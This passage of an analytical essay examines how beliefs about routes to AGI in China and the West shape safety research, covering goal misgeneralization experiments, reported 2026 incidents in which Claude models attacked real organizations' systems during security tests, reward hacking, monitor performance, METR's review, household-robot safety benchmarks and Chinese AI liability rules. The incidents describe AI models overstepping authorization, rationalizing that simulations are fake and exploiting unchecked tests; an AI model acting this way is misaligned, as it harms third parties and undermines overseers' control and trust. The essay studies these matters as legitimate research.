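The respondents were also sympathetic to other routes. Among the 31% who chose to answer questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. Roboticists were probably over-represented in this self-selected group. More than 60% of respondents thought that human-like reasoning would need a large symbolic component, meaning explicit rules and logic, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has long argued for a "third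 generation" of AI that combines symbolic knowledge with learning from data.

Few surveys separate the answers by country. One that does, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), found that respondents from China gave a median of 28 years until human-level AI, compared with 76 years for those from the United States. It classified people by where they had taken their first degree, and many of the Asian respondents worked or studied elsewhere. This suggests that early education, or something that goes with it, affects forecasts even after people move.

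But the survey covered only when respondents expected AGI, not how they thought it would be reached. Someone may expect AGI soon because of larger models, better robots or a breakthrough in neuroscience. The national order doesn't look stable either. *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) reports that Robin Li, the head of Baidu, predicted AGI would take until at least 2034, when Elon Musk was forecasting it for 2026. These are only two businessmen, but Chan also finds that Chinese technology leaders avoid the very short timelines of their American counterparts. If both observations are right, the Chinese went from being the group with shorter timelines to the group with longer ones within about a decade. A deep-rooted national attitude shouldn't change so quickly, though company leaders may differ from researchers.

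These forecasts are also unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023, and that different wordings of a question produced substantially different answers. Researchers comparing countries would also have to translate the questions, including the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI.

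### Criticisms that later results have overtaken

Much of the case against language models in 2023 and 2024 was that they reasoned poorly. Zhu said they could not reason mathematically. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University in Shanghai, called their logical reasoning weak. Hannas and colleagues agreed, adding that there was no theoretical basis for hoping that reasoning would emerge as models got better at predicting the next word.

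Results in mathematics have since undercut this criticism. In 2025 a language model from OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). The Olympiad is a contest for school students, but its problems are new each year and require full proofs.

A second piece of evidence was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. Hannas and colleagues cited scores of about 80% for people and 30% for the best AI systems. In December 2024, a month before their study came out, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the same kind of puzzle when given a lot of computing power. So the general claim that language models can only match patterns from their training text, and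 fail on anything new, has not held up.

These results partly vindicate scaling. The critics were mostly objecting to systems that learned by predicting text, and developers have since added a great deal of training by trial and error. Tang described at the Beijing summit how Zhipu lets its models attempt programming tasks that a computer can check, and rewards them for success. This can be seen as more scaling, with computing power used for practice instead of reading, or as the learning by interaction that Huang asked for, carried out in software. The results fit both descriptions, and critics who said that text alone would never be enough can keep most of their argument.

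Other criticisms have held up better. Lin told the summit that Alibaba's models could see fine details that he, being near-sighted, could not, but had trouble telling left from right. In the household experiment described earlier, GPT-6 Astra recognized that closing the microwave door was dangerous but still hit the cat. Tang still listed memory and continual learning among the things people do far better than models. The people building the models regard these problems as unsolved, though this doesn't prove that language models can't reach AGI.

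The AAAI respondents and the scientists quoted by CSET gave their views before the Olympiad result, so their doubts may have weakened since. Zhu and Zheng made their remarks about reasoning in 2023 and 2024, as did many of their Western counterparts, so the later results count equally against both groups.

### Employers, equipment and state plans

For CSET's contrast, Hannas and colleagues compared statements by senior scientists at Chinese research institutes with the behaviour of American companies. This flaw matters more than the choice of papers, because a Chinese professor and an American company would probably disagree about language models even if the two countries had identical research cultures.

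Within the West, researchers' views do seem to vary with their employer. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI could take over AI research and speed up its own progress. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample is small (182 people were invited), and the study counted only five firms as leading, none of them Chinese. The interviews were also about the speed of progress, not the route to AGI. But the split is similar in China, where Zhu, Zeng and Li Wu work at universities or state institutes and the strongest advocates of scaling run companies.

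Professional and financial interests may explain some of this. Zhu directs an institute whose founding premise would be wrong if language models led to AGI, and Zeng is building a platform for spiking networks. Fortune observes that forecasts of imminent AGI help the American companies justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Maximilian Riesenhuber, a co-author of the CSET study, is a neuroscientist who works on applying knowledge of the brain to AI, and the study recommends more support for alternatives to language models. But people may have chosen their work because they already held these views.

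A lack of equipment offers a simpler explanation for professors' doubts about scaling. Tang recalled a time when a company might have ten thousand graphics processors, the chips that train large models, while a Chinese university had one or none. Professors without these chips can't scale up models, so they have good reason to work on ideas that don't need them. By early 2026, Tang thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps tenfold, and many professors had begun research on large models. If their doubts fade as they get more chips, the lack of equipment was a bigger cause of them than conviction.

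Careers that cross borders make it even harder to explain these views by country alone. Zhu, the most forceful Chinese critic of language models, was a prominent researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he founded BIGAI, and he may have formed his opinion there. Zhang Yaqin co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, and Yao previously worked at OpenAI.

State plans offer better evidence of a national difference. Beijing's 2023 measures for general AI explicitly include embodied and brain-inspired research, and Wu Zhaohui's list of paths for the whole country begins with embodied intelligence. Even here, the emphasis is on language models. Of the five items in the technical development part of the Beijing plan, four concern large models and one concerns the search for other paths.

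It is also unclear how much these plans have to do with AGI. Hannas and colleagues treat AGI as a goal of the Chinese state, while Chan thinks that Beijing cares little about it. China's national AI plan of 2017 mentions the term once, in passing, and the recent "AI+" programme does not mention it. After the Politburo used the term in 2023, the *People's Daily* explained it as the opposite of specialized AI. Chan adds that a government racing to AGI would have hurried to import the best American chips and kept its leading models secret, and Beijing did neither. The *People's Daily* article does describe a system that generalizes as people do, so the translation of the term doesn't settle the argument. Chan's evidence about chips and open models is stronger because it concerns what the government did.

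Officials who treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, don't need to decide which route leads to AGI. They can back language models for office work, robots for factories and brain research for medicine. So a Chinese roboticist who believes that intelligence needs a body can cite a government plan in support, whereas Silver had to persuade investors.

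## How scaling directs attention to misgeneralization and loss of control

A researcher can doubt that larger language models will ever amount to AGI and still worry about how the next one will behave. The worry comes from how developers make these models, and the argument from there to loss of control has several steps.

### From a score to a goal

Developers who scale up models choose the data, the size of the network and a score to improve, and one training procedure yields translation, programming and chemistry together. A computer has to calculate the score billions of times, so developers pick something easy to measure, such as the error in predicting the next word or the number of tests that a program passes. Honesty and harmlessness are much harder to measure, so the score is a stand-in for what the developers want.

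A larger network trained on more data usually scores better, even if no one understands how. Understanding has to come from separate research, which doesn't speed up just because the network grew. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

A good score also doesn't show what goal the network has learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues say misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce skill, and a substitute goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. They think almost every practical problem meets both conditions. Whether the network then learns the substitute depends on which goal is easier to learn, for example because it is easier to recognize or is rewarded more often. They compare this with evolution, which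 selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

A wrong goal can do more damage in a more capable system. Langosco and colleagues draw on older work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) to explain how such a goal could lead to loss of control. A system can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. So it might resist correction or deceive its operators even though nobody trained it to do either.

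Scaling supplies only part of this argument, by explaining why one system would have so many abilities and why nobody would fully understand them. The gap between what a system is scored on and what its developers intend exists in any trained system, and the claim that a system will seek resources and resist being switched off applies to any system with lasting goals. Language models may not have such goals. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, which draws on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, two experts worried only about systems with enough agency, a condition that a language model on its own doesn't meet. Companies have since turned the models into agents that work for many hours without supervision. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because an agent can work on a long task without having a lasting goal.

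### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues presented the CoinRun experiment at a machine-learning conference in 2022 and called their results the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their agent was a neural network that saw only the game's pixels. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorize a route and had to learn to get past enemies and obstacles.

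The researchers moved the coin without training the agent further. The agent then ran to the right-hand end, but it might have been heading for the tall wall there rather than simply moving right, so they ran more experiments, which favoured "move right". They also found that the half of the agent that chooses moves had learned a direction, while the half that predicts future points had learned a location, so such an agent may not have a single goal.

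Counting collected coins can hide misgeneralization, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

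Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Randomizing 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with a narrower kind of variation. During training, the coin lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent could then find it everywhere. A maze game required more variation. The agent had to find a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, and it kept relying on that location until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

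These remedies depend on knowing what to vary. The researchers knew that the coin was always at the right-hand end because they had put it there. In another of their mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training score could not have shown in advance whether it had learned to pursue colour or shape. Nobody has a list of everything that happened to coincide in a language model's training data. More data should break up some of these coincidences, so scaling could reduce misgeneralization as well as cause it.

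### Claude's intrusions into real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' real systems during security tests. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left a connection open. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

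To test these statements, the investigators restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when they made it clearer that the system was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when they added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An unreleased research model had originally stopped on its own once it noticed that the internet was real, but it continued in most reruns.

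Anthropic identified two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue and kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight.

This resembles the CoinRun result in one respect. If every target in a model's training exercises was fake, attacking whatever it could reach was harmless during training, just as running right always led to the coin. But Anthropic couldn't find a root cause, and its training records give this explanation little support. Of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, only 0.5% involved the excuse that the situation wasn't real, while 42.1% involved reasoning that the tests wouldn't check whether the model had broken a rule.

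That second figure fits the worry about stand-in scores much better. In an experiment that also supports this worry, Anthropic trained a variant of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to be more willing to exploit faulty scoring, then placed it in a simulation of another company's security incident. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did.

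The incidents were not loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' strict sense, because people could still stop the models. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that reads the records afterwards did worse, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% once the investigators had removed the model's written reasoning. That monitor, itself a Claude model, had also treated the claim to be in a simulation as true.

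The results also count against a simple version of the scaling argument, in which each new model behaves worse than the last. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are still high, but the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so we can infer little from them about ordinary use.

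### METR's review

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The February rating was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought "low" was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them.

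The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. The company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. By the time the review appeared, METR had also agreed to investigate the underlying incidents, with much wider access to records and staff.

For someone who expects scaling to continue, the reason METR gave is less reassuring than its verdict. Scaling is supposed to overcome limited ability, so a safety case that depends on limited ability will eventually stop holding. This argument is probably the most direct route from belief in scaling to alignment research, and it does not depend on claims about robots or brains.

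### What large models make easy to study

Researchers also choose these problems because they are convenient to study. Anthropic's investigators could rerun an incident from the middle as often as they liked, which is impossible after a robot knocks over a pan of hot oil. They searched about 481 million records of model activity and had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first filter selected. They could create a new test by describing it to another model. Outside the companies, a doctoral student can run similar tests on a smaller, openly available model without a workshop or a safety officer. Philanthropic grants have paid for much of this work.

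Some researchers choose large models because they can study them now, not because they are sure about the route to AGI. Of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven thought the field should concentrate on current models however likely they were to become general, because nobody can yet study an AI built on a future design. This is close to Knorr Cetina's account of science, in which a community prefers problems that its methods can handle, and it would mean that belief in scaling matters less than access to the models.

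The same methods leave other questions unanswered, the most awkward being how a model behaves when it believes its surroundings are real. A model that writes "this is simulated" in a simulation is correct. In the copied incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after writing something similar, so Anthropic can't say how far the results apply outside simulations. Its tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe. Nobody had thought to try an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

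Experiments on language models can also easily miss harm that doesn't come from one model's decisions, because they usually examine one run of one system, or a few systems working together. Rerunning transcripts would not show an institution decaying over twenty years, for example. Some of the interviewed experts worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. David Krueger, one of the CoinRun researchers, saw the world's failure to coordinate as the underlying problem.

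Only people with access can do this work with few resources. Anthropic published the full record of one incident, and METR's October review relied on the company's own account. Outsiders therefore study problems they can reproduce on models available to them, while the companies decide which unexpected behaviors in their own records become research topics.

### Problems older than large language models

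If belief in scaling had produced this agenda, the belief should have come first. The dates mostly point the other way.

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, probably the most influential list of research problems in the field. They wanted to discuss accidents in terms of existing machine learning and avoid speculation about extreme scenarios, so they used a cleaning robot as their running example. GPT-3, the language model that convinced many researchers of the power of scale, came out four years later.

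"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts possible accidents by cause. Developers may give a robot the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and to reward hacking, where the robot earns its score without doing the job. They may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Or the objective may be fine and the trouble may come from how the robot learns. Most of the paper's five problems have recognizable but loose successors in the Claude incidents.

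| Problem in 2016 | Cleaning robot | Closest match in Anthropic's 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase to finish sooner | Harm to outsiders while solving an exercise |
| Reward hacking | Covers a mess so that it no longer sees one | "The tests won't check this" |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask about every object before throwing it out | Claude reads records too numerous for people |
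| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop in an electrical socket | None |
| Distributional shift | Uses office habits on a factory floor | Treats the real internet like an exercise |

Anthropic still uses the term "reward hacking", and it suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to leave their test environments more often than others. Amodei and Olah later helped found the company, so the continuity is partly due to the same people working on the same list of problems. Tong and colleagues' agent loses points for smashing a vat, which closely resembles the vase example from 2016. The list can't depend much on one route to AGI, because it is useful to both a language-model company in San Francisco and a laboratory in Beijing that works on brain-inspired AI.

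The fear of losing control is older still. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to interrupt a fast machine in time, so they should be sure its purpose was the one they really wanted. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats several routes to superintelligence as possible, including emulating a human brain in software, and his argument about control applies to all of them.

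CoinRun also belongs to this older line of thought. Langosco and colleagues took the idea for the cheese maze from Evan Hubinger (2020) and the idea for another of their games from Matthew Barnett (2019), both proposed before chatbots became popular. Krueger also did not expect scaling alone to be enough, and told the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewer that the first human-level AI would probably include many components that nobody had yet invented.

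Belief in scaling, however, also predates large language models. Amodei worked on speech recognition at the Californian laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company. *Deep Speech 2*, a 2015 paper he co-wrote there, reported that errors fell steadily as the training data grew. He had therefore seen the benefits of scale first-hand before he co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016. But transcribing speech with fewer errors is far short of AGI, and nothing in *Concrete Problems* depends on expecting AGI.

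Fear of AI may even have led to some of the scaling. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends building the most advanced models by arguing that a careful company has far more influence on its rivals when it is at the frontier. The critic had pointed to Anthropic's huge computing deals, which have obvious commercial reasons. Still, people who were already worried about AI founded Anthropic, one of the companies that scale hardest, whereas the causal chain requires the scaling to come before the worry.

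DeepSeek and Moonshot also scale up their models. If scaling by itself led researchers to worry about misgeneralization and loss of control, researchers at these companies should arrive at those worries as readily as Anthropic's. If the worries came from an English-language literature that developed in Oxford and around San Francisco, researchers in other countries might take them up late or selectively, however large their models were. Chinese researchers do work on these problems, so the useful evidence would be when they started and whom they cited.

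Scaling did change what researchers do about these fears. Bostrom could only reason about a system that behaves well while people are watching, but Anthropic could edit a record and see whether the behaviour changed. Large models also raised questions that the 2016 list doesn't contain, such as whether a model can tell a test from real use and whether its written reasoning can mislead a monitor. The list's mopping robot produced no written reasoning, but it could electrocute someone, a risk with no counterpart in Anthropic's assessment.

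## How building robots directs attention to physical harm

Engineers, insurers and courts dealt with accidents such as the electrocution of a bystander long before anyone trained a neural network. Researchers who worry about robots injuring people can borrow their methods, whereas nobody has comparable experience with a language model that expresses doubt about whether its surroundings are real. Putting AI in robots may therefore change who studies its failures as well as which failures they study. It may also change whether they look for the remedy in a better-trained model or in a technical standard, a test before sale or a liability rule.

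China is a good place to examine how building robots directs attention to physical harm, because its government has promoted embodied AI since 2023 and many of its leading scientists connect embodied AI with AGI.

### Why a body can look like a safety measure

Proponents of embodied AI want it to learn from contact with the world. A model that has only descriptions can't check them against anything, but a robot reaching for a cup can immediately detect whether the cup is there. In their December 2025 study of Chinese embodied AI, Hannas and colleagues list several possible advantages. Sensory input and physical constraints should make the system less likely to invent facts, and working with people should teach it emotional and social intelligence. Robots in a network could also share what each had learned, which would shorten the path to AGI.

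Some Chinese scientists put the case more strongly. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck in developing AGI. Wang Yequan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, writing with Sun Aixin in Singapore, suggests that embodiment may even belong in the definition of AGI.

Part of the case for building robots is that an AI that makes things up less often and understands people better should cause fewer accidents. Hannas and colleagues think China is on the way to an AGI "more aligned with the totality of human expression". Researchers who believe this have less reason to study robot safety separately, since they expect better robots to be safer anyway. The idea that building robots directs attention to physical harm assumes that people who imagine a machine also imagine how it could fail. Enthusiasts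 may instead see the machine mainly as a way to fix the previous one's failures.

There is little evidence that this remedy works. In the household experiment described earlier, GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot and still hit the cat. A proponent could answer that the model had learned mostly from text rather than through a body. But sharing experience among robots also has a drawback, because a network can spread a mistake as fast as a useful skill.

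### From a city plan to the Five-Year Plan

In November 2023, a few months after Beijing's measures for general AI, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large AI models. Official support for robots was therefore also partly support for scaling AI models. In February 2025, Beijing released a plan to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027.

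In March 2025, Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in China's annual Government Work Report for the first time. About ten provinces and cities also included it or intelligent robots in their own reports. The Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed it that October, and by the spring of 2026 it was a priority in the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030.

Research has grown alongside these policies. Hannas and colleagues counted papers on embodied AI by scholars at Chinese institutions from January 2022 to September 2025, using CSET's own collection and the Chinese database CNKI. The number rose briefly in the first quarter of 2023, grew continuously from the next quarter and spiked in the second quarter of 2025. They link the first rise to the opening of embodied AI centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but their timeline dates Beijing's measures to 30 May and its centre to November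 2023. Some researchers were therefore interested in embodied AI before either, though policy may well have contributed to the later growth.

Tsinghua University leads the count with 43 papers, followed by Peking University with 26 and Zhejiang University with 17. These are small numbers for large universities over nearly four years. Nine of the twelve most productive institutions are in Beijing or Shanghai. The search presumably missed robotics papers that don't use the term "embodied". If so, part of the growth may come from roboticists adopting a fashionable label. The published count also doesn't separate safety papers from the rest or compare China with other countries.

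China's humanoid robots are less advanced than the plans for them. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a study for the think tank MERICS, reports that China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90% of the world total. It also makes more than half a million industrial robots a year, most of them fixed machines that do a single job. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, says humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. Robots shown dancing or kickboxing in videos are usually following a program or a remote operator. Most humanoids work in laboratories, training centres and small trials, where few members of the public come near them, so they have few chances to hurt anyone.

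### How researchers test for dangerous plans

To study harm by household robots, researchers first have to define a harmless plan. *Embodied* safety had no accepted definition for the planning of tasks until recently, according to *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025), which proposes one. Its central condition is

a_i ∈ A_safe(s_{i−1}) for every step i.

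Here s_{i−1} is the state of the home before step i, a_i is the robot's next action, and A_safe(s_{i−1}) is the set of actions that are safe in that state. Lighting a stove might be in the set when the worktop is clear but not when a tea towel is on the burner. The resulting state must also be safe, which rules out a plan that cooks the meal but leaves the gas on. The paper's example is a robot that successfully follows the instruction "cook some food" but creates a fire hazard.

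The formula is simple because it leaves the difficult part, deciding what belongs in the safe set, to people who know about stoves, wiring and cleaning products. While an alignment researcher asks whether the robot is pursuing the goal its designers intended, under this definition a robot can have the right goal, such as cooking when the user wants it to, and still be unsafe.

*SafeAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions, applies a similar idea to robots that take instructions from people. A language model plans the steps of a household task, and an agent carries them out in a simulated environment. Some tasks contain an explicit hazard, and others contain an implicit one that the agent has to notice. Completing a dangerous task counts against the agent because the safe response is to reject it.

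Even agents that used the most advanced language models of the time struggled to reject hazardous tasks. Replacing the language model with a better one improved the agents' planning but hardly improved their awareness of danger. This is worrying because an agent that plans well but doesn't recognize danger will carry out a dangerous instruction more reliably.

The result is from 2024, and models have changed a great deal since. In the 2026 experiment with the cat and the microwave, most models recognized household dangers when asked, but few consistently refused the dangerous instructions. The two tests used different scenes, so comparing them can't show how much models have improved. Both also took place in simulation. Hannas and colleagues point out how hard it is to establish whether Chinese teams can transfer abilities from simulators to real surroundings, and it is just as unclear whether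 safe behavior would transfer.

The Shanghai benchmark fits the causal chain only partly. It comes from the university where Lu works, and Lu believes that AGI needs a body. But the benchmark tests language models connected to a robot, so it reflects scaling as much as embodiment. Its recommended remedy also combines the two, with changes to the robot's architecture and safer training of the language model.

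### How Chinese courts treat chatbots and cars

An injury caused by a robot can also lead to a lawsuit over compensation. On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance on disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance creates no new law, but it carries considerable authority with judges applying existing law.

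The third article of 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) makes fault the general rule for liability, which judges should apply unless a law specifically provides for another. A victim then generally has to show that the developer, provider or user did something wrong. The judge should consider how autonomous the system was, how well people could foresee the harm and what they did to prevent it. Under the seventh article, which covers chatbots and other generative services, a provider becomes liable if a chatbot's output damages someone's reputation or privacy and the provider fails to act promptly after a complaint.

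The court treats AI products, including cars, separately. Sun Haoliang, a law professor in Xi'an, explains why in 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026). An AI product with a physical form, such as a self-driving car, acts directly on people's bodies and property, so product liability applies and the question is whether the product was defective. Generative AI produces information, which doesn't directly cause bodily injury, so the victim has to prove fault. Sun reads this rule as covering even high-risk medical or financial AI, although the provider has to take more care in those cases.

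This distinction between software and machines is Sun's interpretation and doesn't depend on any theory of AGI. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the drafters considered different liability rules for different uses of AI a necessary consequence of the Civil Code. In other words, older law had already separated services from products, and judges are now sorting AI into those two categories.

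In an earlier case in Hangzhou, a chatbot gave a user false information and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to Gowling WLG, an international law firm, the court held that the promise didn't bind the company and classed generative AI as a service, so strict product liability didn't apply. A court that assesses fault in this way may ask whether the provider screened for illegal content, warned users about the tool's limits and took practical steps to improve accuracy. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports these three questions from one such case.

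In the other case, Dai, Li and Yuan (2026) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that a car's automatic emergency brake couldn't detect certain targets in certain situations. A court in Taizhou decided this was not a defect, because the manual had clearly told the user about the limitation. An engineer reading the decision might conclude that the company should find out where its system fails and document it. That would encourage testing, but it gives the company less reason to fix the failure. In another case, a court did find an electric car defective because it was unreasonably dangerous.

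The new guidance also covers driver-assistance systems that switch themselves off a second before a collision and hand control back to the driver. *临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* (刘, 2026) reports that a victim can now claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller if a defect and the driver's own fault combined to cause the damage. Judges can also require a company to hand over complete and accurate records of what the system did. This gives them more power over the evidence than METR had, since METR could examine Anthropic's safety claims only on terms that Anthropic had accepted, but judges can use that power only after a crash.

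The rules for humanoid robots are less settled. In June 2026 Wang Jiangqiao, a judicial official in Hangzhou, outlined a system of "layered liability" for harm by AI robots (Li, 2026, *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*). The industry ministry published a system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI the same year. Lawyers at Han Kun interpret the standards as a response to questions of physical safety and responsibility that arise once AI acts in the physical world (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*).

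| Product | Typical harm | Question for the court | Rules before an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | False or defamatory statements | Was the provider at fault? | Algorithm filing, security assessment and labelling |
| Car with driver assistance | Crash | Did a defect, the driver or both cause it? | Mandatory safety standard from January 2027 |
| Humanoid robot | Collision or fall | Who is responsible at each layer? | Standards system published in 2026 |

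The rules for cars are the most developed, and a draft revision of the traffic law would make a car's manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed while its automated driving mode is on. Hardly anyone considers driver assistance a serious route to AGI. The rules are advanced because cars are already killing and injuring people on public roads, while most humanoids are still in trials. This suggests that exposure to accidents does more to create safety rules than the belief that a technology will lead to AGI.

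### How much of the enthusiasm reaches safety

Safety is not prominent in the plans of embodied AI's Chinese supporters, which suggests that belief in embodied AI does not lead directly to research on physical harm. In March 2025, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence issued a white paper that divides the field into 15 key areas, one of which is safety. That area may include protection against hackers, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The other areas include perception, navigation, dialogue, and consciousness and emotion.

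Other documents that Hannas and colleagues collected give a similar impression. The first China Embodied AI Conference, in 2024, had 14 panels, including one on touch and one on medical AI, but none had safety in its title. As Hannas and colleagues summarize it, Beijing's 2025 action plan has no key task specifically about safety, although two tasks involve platforms for testing robots.

Lists of topics are a crude measure of work on physical safety. A robot with better perception will collide with fewer people, so a roboticist may reduce physical harm without writing the word "safety". One area out of 15 could also receive far more than a fifteenth of the money. Still, Chang and colleagues at MERICS also conclude that work on capabilities is "vastly outpacing safety research". They base this on a survey of the weaknesses of embodied AI and the ways to attack it, which is better evidence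 of how many problems there are than of how many people are working on them. They also mention an attempt to catch up, a roadmap for safe and trustworthy embodied intelligence that researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, East China Normal University and Tsinghua proposed in September 2025.

Not every technical standard is a safety standard. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades embodied systems by their perception, decision-making, autonomy and ability to generalize. The fifth and highest grade is AGI. A company could earn a higher grade without showing that its robot is harmless. Standards also serve economic purposes, such as making parts and data compatible. China has about 150 makers of humanoid robots, and Chang and colleagues think a new standards committee may reduce that number.

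Standards still give engineers much of the authority over what counts as a safe robot. Company representatives sit on the humanoid committee, and standards are one of the main activities of the state-backed robot centre in Beijing. Sun expects judges to rely on appraisers and technical investigators when a case reaches court. Eight leading universities have announced plans for a degree in embodied intelligence, which should produce more people with this expertise. Whether these graduates work on preventing injuries will depend on what they are taught and which jobs they find.

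Robots also raise concerns that have little to do with injury. Chang and colleagues at MERICS give more space to unemployment than to accidents, citing estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs. In *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理*, the legal scholars 李 and 陈 (2025) focus mainly on privacy, because a robot that moves around a home collects data about everyone in it. They propose that robots pass an impact assessment and a data-protection certification before going on sale. Lawyers at Han Kun say a robot that imitates a person might also manipulate the user's emotions.

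Some of these concerns lead back to alignment. The philosopher Yang Qingfeng told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that people should treat a humanoid as a "potential other" and not purely as a tool. Yang wants to keep some of the robot's basic values fixed while letting it learn without supervision. This proposal is much closer to the altruistic agent on the grid than to a collision standard.

### Country or product

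In this small sample, the comparison proposed earlier shows no difference between the dangers that robotics laboratories in China and Germany study. The Shanghai benchmark and the German institute's experiment both test whether household robots refuse hazardous instructions. The two teams may have chosen the same question because they work with similar machines, or because they found it in the same international literature. The second explanation would make the similarity weaker evidence that what a laboratory builds shapes what it studies. Neither explanation requires a specifically Chinese research culture to account for the Shanghai work.

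Japan helped develop ISO 13482, an international safety standard for service robots, which work for people outside industrial production. In April 2026 its economy ministry (経済産業省) also published *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, a guide to how civil liability applies to the use of AI. A country with service robots to certify has good reason to want a standard, whatever its scientists believe about AGI. Countries may still differ in how early or how strictly they act, and Japan's part in the standard could reflect national priorities as well as the needs of its robot makers.

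Google DeepMind offers a better comparison because the employer is the same in both cases. Its agenda for AGI safety, described earlier, leaves "mistakes" to ordinary safety engineering. But Google DeepMind also develops models that control robots, and Chang and colleagues credit it with originating the vision-language-action model. It has a robot safety benchmark called ASIMOV. A company known for scaling therefore studies physical harm when its models control robots.

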